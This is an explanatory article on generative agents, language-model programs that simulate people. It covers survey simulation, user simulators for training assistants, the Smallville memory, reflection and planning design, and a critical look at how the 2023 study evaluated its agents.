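# Generative agents: simulating people with language models, and using the simulations as data

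## Simulated people and what they may replace

A generative agent is a computer program that uses a language model and stored information about a real or invented person to simulate that person's behaviour. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for the twenty-five inhabitants of a small computer-game town, each of which planned its days, talked to its neighbours and kept a record of what had happened to it. Since then, researchers have interviewed more than a thousand real people and built an agent of each, and AI developers have used much simpler simulated people as practice users for their products. Whether any of these can replace a real person depends a good deal on the job, since a game designer and a pollster want different things from the replacement.

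### From predicting text to playing a person

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It computes $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$, the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

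Developers set the probabilities by training the model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Predicting such text well requires some working model of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence has to reflect what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same is true of the next post in a forum argument. The model therefore learns to imitate people as a by-product of its training.

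A model fresh from this training continues whatever text it receives, which makes it awkward to use. Instruction tuning is further training that turns it into an assistant, a model that answers users' requests helpfully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, InstructGPT. Human labellers compared pairs of outputs, and the developers used those preferences as a reward signal to adjust GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The architecture stayed the same. Marks and colleagues favour the view that the helpful assistant is one of many characters the model can play, and that the further training selects and refines it.

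A persona prompt gives the model a different character by describing a person and telling it to answer as that person. For example, the prompt might say "You are a libertarian" and then give a survey question. Instruction tuning makes this easy because it trains the model to do what the prompt says, but it may also make the simulation less realistic. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With some newer models, including the ChatGPT and GPT-4 models they tested for a 2023 revision, most participants gave the exact answer, 660 degrees Celsius. Older models didn't do this. Most people don't know the figure, so participants who give it represent the public poorly. Aher and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that makes assistants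 truthful, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Any detail about a person that a persona prompt leaves out stays open until the conversation requires an answer, and a second run may fill it in differently. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the player gives up, reads the answer and then has the program generate it again, the object sometimes changes, although each version fits all the earlier replies, because the program never picked an object. One remedy is to write each answer down and feed it back to the model, which is among the things a generative agent's memory does.

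### Rules, scripts and agendas

Researchers simulated people long before language models. In agent-based modelling, a social science method, the researcher writes rules for individual agents, lets them interact, and watches what happens to the group. The famous example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which consisted of dots on a grid like a chessboard. It showed that communities can end up segregated even when each person has only a slight preference for neighbours of the same race (Stanford HAI, *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, 2023). The model is simple enough that anyone can see which rule produces the result. But the dots can only move, and *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent designed for one setting, such as a financial market, may be useless in another.

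Game designers wanted characters that give an illusion of life. In games such as *The Sims* and *Mass Effect*, writers and programmers specify by hand what a character does in each situation. Park and colleagues argue that no one can write enough rules to cover an open world. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, produced superhuman players of *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*. Those games provide a score because each match has a winner, but there is no comparable measure of whether a character is a convincing neighbour.

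For AI developers, the most important forerunner is the user simulator, a model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. It comes from work on telephone-style dialogue systems. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes an influential one built from rules and hand-set probabilities. Its simulated user has a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and a list of facts to obtain, such as the bar's name and phone number. It also has an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. Each turn, it takes one or more items off the top. If the system offers a wine bar, a rule puts a correction on top of the stack, and the simulated user next says "No, beer please!"

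Schatzmann and colleagues trained a tourist-information system on about 60,000 of these conversations, awarding 20 points for a successful conversation and deducting one for every turn. Forty volunteers then held 160 conversations with the system, and it recommended a correct venue in 145 of them (90.6%), even though its speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. This is strong evidence that a crude simulated user can train a system that works for real users, at least when the task is as narrow as finding a bar. The trial does not show how much better a system trained on real users would have been, and Schatzmann and colleagues say theirs was not necessarily optimal.

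The approach did not scale well. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) found that writing rules was laborious and error-prone even for restaurant search. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) identified the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of training dialogue systems on simulated users. According to *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), there was no widely accepted way to measure that gap.

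### The first experiments with language models

Language models removed the need to write rules for how simulated people behave. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to fill online communities that did not exist yet. A designer supplied the community's purpose, its rules and about ten example members, and the system expanded these into a thousand members and generated their posts, including posts by trolls. To test the system, the team regenerated 50 real Reddit communities, all founded after GPT-3's release, and showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated. The judges mistook the generated conversation for the real one 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the posts looked like Reddit posts, but not that a given community would develop as the simulation did, which the team said they were not trying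 to predict. They wanted to help designers notice problems before launch, and the sixteen designers who tried the tool found uses and abuses that they had not thought of.

Argyle and colleagues aimed at real populations. They took thousands of respondents from American political surveys, turned each one's demographic answers into a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), and let GPT-3 continue the text. They called the method silicon sampling. Its logic is a correction for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

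$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

and the researcher takes $P(B)$, the mix of backstories, from a representative survey, leaving the model to supply only $P(V \mid B)$, how people with that backstory vote. Everything then rests on the model getting $P(V \mid B)$ right. In one of their tests, simulated and real respondents each listed four words describing Republicans or Democrats, and human judges attributed 61.2% of the simulated lists and 61.7% of the real ones to a human. Argyle and colleagues found close agreement for many subgroups, and said plainly that this did not mean the model could simulate a specific individual.

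Economists were less concerned with accuracy. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed treating the model as a *Homo silicus* which, like the idealised *Homo economicus* of economic theory, is wrong in detail but useful for working out what to test on people. In one experiment, run on GPT-4 in the paper's 2026 revision, the model judges a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. In the original 1986 survey, the price rose from $15 to $20, and about 82% of respondents called that unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues varied the new price and gave the model six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, collecting 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning personas objected more, and larger increases drew more objections.

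These answers are sensible, but in about half of the combinations all 100 were identical. A hundred real socialists would be unlikely to agree so completely. The model may also be repeating a known result, because its training text includes published social science. To check for this, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages and replaced the shovels with other goods, and they found the same pattern.

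### What simulated people are for

Some simulated people are interactive characters. They populate games, or let someone rehearse a difficult conversation, and no real counterpart need exist.

Other simulated people serve as research subjects, answering surveys and taking part in experiments in place of volunteers, which risks producing false findings about real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a test on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Because they produce significant results so readily, the models are suitable for choosing what to study next but not for confirming it. Hullman and colleagues conclude that agreement in one setting cannot rule out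 systematic bias in another, and that researchers who want firm estimates should combine the simulated answers with a sample of human ones and correct statistically for the difference.

The remaining use of simulated people is as conversation partners for assistants. A user simulator can generate conversations for training or evaluating an assistant. Today developers usually build one either by telling an assistant model to act as a user (a role-played simulator) or by training a model on messages that real users wrote (a fine-tuned simulator). Simulated users are cheap and can be used repeatedly. Balog and Zhai (2023) explain in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that studies with real users are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly, because people tire and learn, and that trying an unfinished system on live customers may annoy them.

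### Four standards and a broken lamp

Suppose a customer, Ruth, buys a lamp online and it arrives with a cracked shade. She opens a chat with the shop's AI assistant to return it. The shop has also built a simulated Ruth from her order history and old messages.

The simulated Ruth greets the assistant, gives the order number, describes the crack in two tidy sentences and asks for a refund. Anyone reading the chat would find it convincing, so it meets the standard of believability, which measures only how convincing observers find an agent's behaviour, whether or not any real person would act that way. The real Ruth typed "lamp broken", had to be asked twice for the order number, and took store credit because she wanted to get off the chat. The simulation failed on nearly every point when judged by accuracy about an individual, meaning whether the agent does what that particular person does.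 No observer could have known this without seeing the real Ruth's chat.

The shop may only need to know how many customers will accept store credit, not whether Ruth will. That requires accuracy about a population. Suppose 30 of every 100 customers accept it and 70 insist on a refund. One simulator picks 30 of 100 simulated customers at random to accept store credit. It gets the total exactly right, and on average it is right about 58 of the individuals ($0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$). Another simulator makes every customer insist on a refund. It is right about 70 individuals, but it predicts that nobody will accept store credit.

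This also happens in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on reactions to a Chinese company's stock collapse. Giving the models more facts about each person generally made them more accurate about individuals, with diminishing returns, but sometimes worsened the match to the whole population. Adding more simulated people didn't fix this. The population results stabilized at around 50 to 100 people, because adding people averages out random variation but doesn't remove a bias they share. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites the opposite tradeoff, in which matching a population's answers more closely lowered accuracy on single responses.

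Averaging across people can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is, because a simulator can get the average working day about right while getting each worker's day wrong. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated office workers with real ones on 13 measures of how they spent their time, and the error looked smaller after averaging on every measure.

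The data must also be useful for the shop's task, so the shop has to specify what that task is. If it wants to choose between two assistants, the simulated customers need only rank the better one first. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) imagine two assistants that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators pick the right winner, but the first would lead the shop to expect four times the winner's real score. For training, Bernard and Balog set a different goal, that the simulated user should act as real users do in the same situation. In several cases in their experiments, one simulator beat another on this similarity but was worse at predicting an assistant's performance, so calling a simulator "realistic" is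 too vague to recommend it.

A simulator also doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Balog and Zhai note that tests of search engines rely on incomplete judgments of which documents are relevant, yet still tend to rank the engines correctly. A crude program that types "lamp broken" and gives the order number only on request would not pass for a real customer, but it would expose an assistant that forgets to ask. The polite simulated Ruth would not expose this mistake, because she gives the number in her first message. An assistant trained on thousands of customers like her would get no practice in asking for it.

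## How a generative agent remembers, reflects and plans

A simulated customer such as Ruth has to stay in character for one short chat, but the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 had to stay in character for two days, without a scripted schedule, in a town where each had twenty-four neighbours. A persona prompt is not enough for this because it describes an agent as it was before the simulation began. It doesn't include whom the agent met this morning or whether it has already had lunch.

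Park and colleagues left the language model as it was and built a program around it. The program records events, picks out the ones that are relevant to the present moment, and puts those in the prompt. A full record of events did not fit in a prompt in 2023, and Park and colleagues warn that it can also distract the model from the few entries that matter. They describe the agents in human terms, as waking up, forming opinions and going to places, but they explain in a footnote that this is shorthand and implies no more real agency than an animated Disney character has.

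### Smallville and its inhabitants

The town, Smallville, looks like a simple video game in the style of *The Sims*. It has houses, a college with a dormitory, a cafe, a bar, a park and a few shops. Each agent is a small figure, with emojis over its head showing its current action. A user can watch, enter the town as a character, or change the state of an object. If a user changes Isabella Rodriguez's stove from "turned on" to "burning" while she is making breakfast, she turns it off and starts breakfast again. A user can also speak to an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as an instruction. When a user speaking as John Lin's inner voice told him to run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

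An agent starts with only a one-paragraph description. John's describes him as a pharmacy keeper who loves to help people. It mentions his wife Mei, a college professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory, and lists which neighbours he knows and what he thinks of some of them. The program splits the paragraph at the semicolons between statements and stores each statement as one of John's first memories.

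These go into the memory stream, a plain-language list of everything the agent has observed, concluded and planned. Each entry has a short description, the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it. During a morning at the cafe where she works, Isabella might gain the entries "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". Facts about who the agent is go in the same list as everyday observations, so John's marriage is stored alongside things he walked past on the way to work.

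At each time step, the game sends the agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, and the program adds these observations to the stream. The program also retrieves relevant older memories and gives them to the model with the new observations. The model either continues the agent's current action or writes a new one. The game carries out the action, which becomes a new observation for the agent and anyone nearby.

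### Choosing which memories to use

Suppose someone asks Isabella what she is passionate about these days. When Park and colleagues gave the model a summary of all her experiences, it produced a bland answer about collaborating on events and keeping the cafe clean. When they gave it only relevant memories, the answer was about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party. The answer therefore depends a good deal on which memories the program selects, and it selects them by scoring every memory in the stream on recency, importance and relevance.

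Recency depends on $h$, the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory:

$$\text{recency} = 0.995^{h}$$

A memory's recency halves after about 138 hours, nearly six days, without being retrieved. Each retrieval resets $h$ to zero, so a memory that is retrieved often keeps a high recency.

When the program creates a memory, the language model rates its importance as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing one's teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. A memory can be useful without being poignant. An empty refrigerator, for example, should change what Isabella does about dinner. And because the model rates each memory only at its creation, an event that seems minor at first keeps its low score even if it later turns out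 to matter.

Relevance measures how closely a memory matches the current situation, which the program puts into words as a query. It uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with a great many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a query with embedding $q$ and a memory with embedding $m$,

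$$\text{relevance} = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Since a rating out of 10 would swamp a similarity below 1, the program first rescales each measure over all the memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

It then adds the three results:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency}' + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance}' + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}'$$

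Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt, as many as fit.

Here is an invented example. A customer asks Isabella what is happening on 14 February, and her stream holds just three memories.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Similarity, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
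| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 1.29 |
| Planning the Valentine's Day party | 24 | 0.887 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 5 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.82 |

The party plan correctly ranks first, but recency adds nothing to its score. The raw recency values differ by only about 0.11, and rescaling stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 1, so a memory one day old gets a recency score of 0. Rescaling also makes each memory's score depend on which other memories are in the stream. Adding a fourth memory that the program last retrieved two weeks ago, with importance 1 and similarity 0.20, raises the party plan's score from 2.00 to 2.87.

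The formula's numbers look arbitrary, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use it. Some systems copy only part of it. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from the simulation-building library Mesa-LLM, keeps the 0.995, the rescaling and the equal weights, but rates importance from 1 to 5 and does not yet calculate relevance. Without relevance, the pastries in the example would come first with 1.14 and the party plan second with 1.00, and the program would retrieve the same memories whatever the customer asked.

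### Reflection

Retrieval can only find what is in the stream, and answering some questions requires a conclusion that no single observation contains. Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in Smallville, is writing a paper on gentrification. A user asks him which of the people he knows he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations, the agent picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour, because the two meet most often, though only in passing. Maria Lopez, who works hard on her own research in a different field, would be a more sensible choice, but to choose her the agent needs to have concluded that both she and Klaus care about research.

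Park and colleagues call such a conclusion a reflection. The program adds up the importance ratings of the latest events, and when the sum passes 150, it starts a round of reflection. If events average 3 points, that takes about fifty events. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day.

In a round of reflection, the program gives the model the 100 most recent records in the stream and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It uses each question as a query to retrieve relevant memories from the whole stream, which can include older events. Then it numbers the retrieved statements and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stores each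 insight in the stream as a new memory, with pointers to its evidence.

Since reflections are memories too, later rounds of reflection can retrieve them and draw further conclusions. This produces trees with observations at the bottom, for example that Klaus is reading a book on gentrification or that he is talking to a librarian about his project. The next level up contains conclusions about his interests, and higher levels contain more abstract statements about what sort of person he is. Klaus chose Maria when he had reflections in his memory stream.

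The pointers let a person trace a conclusion back to the events behind it, but the architecture has no step that checks whether the conclusion follows from them. If the model infers something false, the program stores it the same way it stores an observation, and later reflections may build on it. Klaus is also fictional, so his answer can't be compared with a real person's. The example shows reflection improving believability, but not whether it would make an agent modeled on a real person more accurate.

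Changing the threshold of 150 changes how the agents develop. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Each agent had a written profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it could revise only when it reflected. Within 40 time steps, five agents had revised their profiles when the threshold was 40, two at 80 and one at 150. Ng and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact counts mean little, but the decrease is expected because a higher threshold gives an agent fewer occasions to reflect.

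### Planning the day

If a language model is asked what Klaus should be doing at noon, then asked again at 12:30 and at 1:00, it has him eat lunch all three times. Each answer is reasonable for the time of day, but the sequence is absurd. To prevent this, Park and colleagues have the model plan the day in advance and then fill in the details.

Each morning the program prompts the model with a summary of the agent and of its previous day, followed by the beginning of a numbered list. The model completes the list as a rough plan with five to eight entries. Eddy Lin, the music student, plans to go to classes at 10:00, work on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00, have dinner at 5:30, and finish his assignments and go to bed by 11:00. The program then asks the model to divide these entries into pieces about an hour long, so that the afternoon begins with brainstorming and includes a break at 4:00.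 The model then divides those pieces into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 Eddy has a snack, at 4:05 he takes a short walk, and at 4:50 he tidies his workspace. The program fills in these finest steps only shortly before they are due, to avoid wasting work on plans that may change.

Each plan entry gives a place, a starting time and a duration. Entries go into the memory stream, so retrieval can return what an agent intends to do as well as what it has seen. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at the cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at 1:00 and takes a walk in the park at 3:00.

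The program also uses the stream to build the summary of the agent that opens this prompt and many of the others. It retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about its recent progress in life. The model summarizes each set, and the program adds the agent's name, age and traits. The program stores the result and refreshes it at intervals, which saves calls to the model. Because the summary changes as memories accumulate, the agent can develop, but nothing in the stream keeps its original character fixed.

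### Reacting and talking

At each time step, the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent's latest observations require a change of plan. Without this check, an agent would continue with its plan even if it saw a fire. Usually no change is needed, as when a painter notices her easel and keeps painting.

In an example from Park and colleagues, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The program searches John's memories for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. The resulting summary is that Eddy is John's son, is working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. Given this summary, the model outputs that John might ask Eddy about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and begins a conversation between the two.

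The program writes the conversation one line at a time. It bases John's first line on his summary of Eddy and his intention to ask about the music. It then treats John's line as another event that Eddy may or may not react to. If Eddy reacts, the program retrieves what he knows about John and uses that and the conversation so far to write his reply. The conversation continues until one of the agents ends it.

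News can spread through town this way. After a chat with Eddy one morning, John could tell Mei that their son had left for school and was enjoying his new piece. Park and colleagues mention that a single prompt could write both sides of a conversation, which would require fewer model calls. But that prompt would contain both agents' memories, making it harder to stop one agent from using something only the other should know.

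### Turning sentences into moves

The language model produces only text, but a game needs positions and objects. To connect them, Park and colleagues represent the town as a tree. The town is the root, houses and shops branch off it, rooms branch off those, and the objects in the rooms are the leaves. The program turns a branch into a sentence such as "there is a stove in the kitchen".

Each agent has its own copy of part of this tree. The copy starts with the agent's home, workplace and usual shops, and grows as the agent explores. If something changes in a building while the agent is away, the copy stays out of date until the agent returns.

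When Eddy is about to take a walk, the program lists the areas he knows and prompts the model to pick one, preferably the one he is already in. The model picks the family's house. The program then lists the parts of the house, the model picks the garden, and ordinary video-game route-finding code moves the figure there. The program updates objects in a similar way. If Isabella is making espresso for a customer, the program prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state, and the machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

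### What longer prompts have changed

Running the agents takes many separate requests to the model, including one to rate the importance of each observation, several to add detail to each plan, and one for each line of conversation. Park and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because developers could still get access to GPT-4 only by invitation. Simulating 25 agents for two days cost thousands of dollars and took several days. The researchers expected that memory, planning and reflection would remain the basis of such agents as models improved. Human raters preferred the full design to versions with parts switched off.

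Since then, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, has grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). An agent with a modest history no longer needs to select memories just to make them fit. For example, the 2024 agents simulating 1,052 real people each have a whole interview transcript in the prompt.

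Selecting memories still saves a lot of money. *ZenBrain* (2026) tests a model on 500 questions about long conversation histories. The model answered 52.2% correctly with the full history in the prompt, using roughly 105,000 tokens per question, and 47.7% with five retrieved passages, using about 960. These counts leave out the work of building the memory, so the real saving is smaller. For a single question, 4.5 percentage points may well be worth the extra tokens, but if 25 agents in a town each made 1,000 requests with prompts of these sizes, they would use about 2.6 billion tokens with full histories and 24 million with retrieval.

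A longer window also doesn't store anything once a session ends, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out, and it doesn't organise months of records or delete what should go. Recent systems have therefore kept a memory outside the prompt but let the model manage much of it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days of real time. The agents were AI residents with roles such as "risk researcher", not imitations of people, so the experiment is evidence about memory design but not realism. Each prompt lists an agent's stored memories, its relationships, and dated summaries of past experiences and conversations. It also includes recent conversations that the system has not yet summarised.

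In Smallville, the program determined when to search an agent's memory and what to look for. In Emergence World, events are still logged automatically, but the model calls tools to search the log, save a fact or delete one. It also reflects by writing a diary and plans by keeping a to-do list and daily routines. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces the idea of an agent that manages its own memory to a system called MemGPT, and finds the same idea in the memory files of current coding agents. Ng and colleagues made a smaller change of this kind in MICROVERSE. They kept the importance ratings from 1 to 10 and the reflection threshold, but replaced embeddings with an index of the agent's memories, which the model receives and uses to request entries.

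Other new systems stay close to the original. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) simulates agents who host and attend events, and still rates memories for importance and retrieves them by a weighted score. *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, keeps reflection but limits how many conclusions accumulate. Each agent reflects once, at the end of the simulated day, and the model proposes up to four conclusions with supporting evidence. The program compares these with similar conclusions already in memory. If a new conclusion agrees with an old one, the program merges them and adds the new evidence. It discards conclusions with too little support, adds at most three new ones a day, and keeps no more than 100 per agent.

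The single list of memories has proved harder to defend. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue that as the list grows, recent trivia crowd out an agent's core traits, and other agents influence it too easily. They store the agent's identity separately, as a network of linked facts about its beliefs, values and traits. Before each action, the program looks up the relevant facts, for example that Alice is politically conservative, and adds them to the prompt alongside the retrieved memories.

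To test this, Platnick and colleagues simulated a mayoral election with five agents, including Alice and a progressive rival, Bob. They compared agents that had the identity store with agents built to the 2023 design, using three language models. By the fourth time step, the agents with the store recalled their assigned identities better with every model. This supports storing identity separately from daily events, but the simulation lasted only seven steps, each representing one hour, which is a short test of a problem they attribute to long histories. They also evaluated only the two candidates, whose identities they had written by hand.

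## Human ratings of the agents and two days in a simulated town

Park and colleagues evaluated their 2023 design in two ways. They asked people to rank the agents' answers to interview questions, and they ran the town for two game days to measure how far news spread, how many agents got to know each other and who came to a party. The rankings are good evidence that memory, planning and reflection make an agent more convincing. The results from the town are weak evidence about how real towns behave, but they are better known, and *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes them as the most-cited numbers in the field.

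### Interviewing the agents

The agents answer questions in plain language, so the researchers could interview them. They wrote 25 questions, five of each type:

- Self-knowledge questions ask the agent to introduce itself or describe a typical weekday.
- Memory questions ask about people and events, such as who is running for mayor.
- Planning questions ask what the agent will be doing at a certain time.
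- Reaction questions present a small emergency, such as a burning breakfast.
- Reflection questions ask for a judgment about someone, such as what they would like for their birthday.

The researchers collected five answers to each question. Four came from the language model, which answered as the agent with varying amounts of the agent's memory stream available. The fifth came from a crowdworker, someone paid for small online tasks, who had watched a replay of the agent's two days and answered in character.

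Another 100 people acted as raters. Each watched the replay of one randomly chosen agent and could look up anything in its memory stream. The rater then saw one question of each type with all five answers, and ranked the five versions from most to least believable.

To turn the rankings into scores, Park and colleagues used TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research developed to rank players on Xbox Live. It treats each ranking as the result of a match and gives every player a rating, $\mu$, and a deviation, $\sigma$. The documentation of Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill*, a free software version of the system, gives the chance that player A beats player B as

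$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ represents how much a player's performance varies from match to match. The default $\beta$ is 4.17. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published ratings, assuming that the researchers kept the default settings.

| Version | What it could draw on | Rating | Chance that the full design ranks above it |
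|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 | |
| No reflection | Observations and plans | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworker | A replay of the agent's life | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory | Nothing in the memory stream | 21.21 | 93% |

Every difference between two versions was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory.

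The agents' answers illustrate these differences. Abigail Chen, an animator, had met Rajiv Patel, but without her observations she denied knowing him. When she had them, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, but didn't know what to give him for his birthday unless she had her reflections. She then suggested books or software about music composition, because he was interested in its mathematical side.

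### An effect of eight standard deviations

Park and colleagues put the gap between the full design and the version without memory at $d = 8.16$, or eight standard deviations. This is an astonishing number. The statistic is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $s$ is normally the spread among individual cases. With a $d$ of 8, two groups have practically no overlap, so the full design should win essentially every time. The table implies that it loses to the version without memory about 7 times in 100.

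The published $d$ only makes sense if the divisor $s$ is TrueSkill's $\sigma$, which was about 0.7 for every version. This is a problem because $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about a rating and, as Microsoft Research explains, usually shrinks as more results come in. With four times as many raters, $\sigma$ would be roughly half as large and $d$ roughly twice as large, even if the pattern of answers stayed the same. The same calculation gives a $d$ of about 2.5 for the difference between the crowdworkers and the version without memory, which was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test.

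The figure also seems to belong to a different comparison. Dividing by the average deviation of the two versions gives about 12 for the full design against no memory, and 8.16 for the version without reflection against no memory:

$$\frac{29.89 - 21.21}{0.71} \approx 12.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{26.88 - 21.21}{0.695} \approx 8.16$$

So the researchers probably used the wrong row. Correcting the slip wouldn't help much, since 12 has the same flaw as 8.

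A more meaningful figure comes from the paper's significance test, the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of several groups. Its statistic, $H$, was 150.29 for 500 ranks, five from each of 100 raters. Dividing $H$ by 499 shows that about 30% of the variation in ranks depends on which version wrote the answers, which is a large effect by the usual standards. The other 70% comes from disagreement among raters and from differences among the agents and questions they happened to get.

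### How fair the comparison was

All four model versions answered from memories that the full design had created, and nobody simulated a town whose inhabitants couldn't reflect or plan. Park and colleagues explain that separate simulations would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. They also argue that their method probably understates the differences between versions, because a reduced agent would have had a different and less coherent two days to talk about. This is plausible, but because the versions shared the same memories, the experiment tested how agents describe their lives rather than how they behave. For example, planning was meant to stop Klaus from eating three lunches in a row, and an interview about his schedule is a poor way to check whether it did.

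The questions also favored the full design. Three of the five types correspond to the three kinds of memory, so a version that lacks one kind is bound to struggle with some questions. An agent with no access to its memory stream can't know who is running for mayor, though any competent language model can say what to do about a burning breakfast. The ratings combine all the types, so they depend on the mix of questions as well as the agents' quality.

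The crowdworkers were playing a fictional character whose life they had just watched, and they had little reason to do it exceptionally well, so their low rating doesn't show that the agents outperform people in general. Park and colleagues say that they didn't intend this baseline to represent the best a human could do. A skilled novelist or actor might well have beaten the agents, and a real person answering questions about their own life would have been a different comparison.

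Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object to believability ratings in general. They note that untrained people are bad at recognising AI-generated material, and that tests that even poor material will pass are fairly easy to design, for instance by showing each text on its own instead of next to a real one. The 2023 raters saw all five answers together, which makes their rankings more informative than isolated scores, but none of the five was the true answer. The raters could check whether an answer fitted the agent's memory stream and sounded natural, which is what a game designer would want to know.

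### Two days in Smallville

For the other evaluation, the researchers let the 25 agents interact for two game days without intervening. At the start, only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about the Valentine's Day party she intended to hold at Hobbs Cafe. The researchers had given her this intention and written into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party.

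Isabella invited friends and customers as she ran into them, and spent the afternoon of 13 February decorating the cafe. Maria, a regular there, agreed to help. That night Maria invited Klaus to come with her, and he accepted.

After the two days, the researchers asked every agent whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor. Because language models sometimes make things up, the researchers searched the memory stream of each agent that claimed to know for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one every time. Eight of the 25 agents, including Sam, knew about Sam's candidacy, and 13, including Isabella, knew about the party.

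The researchers don't describe a similar check on the agents that answered "no". In the interview experiment, Rajiv had heard that Sam was running, but said he hadn't been following the election too closely. An agent that answered this way here would probably count as uninformed, so the figures may understate how far the news travelled.

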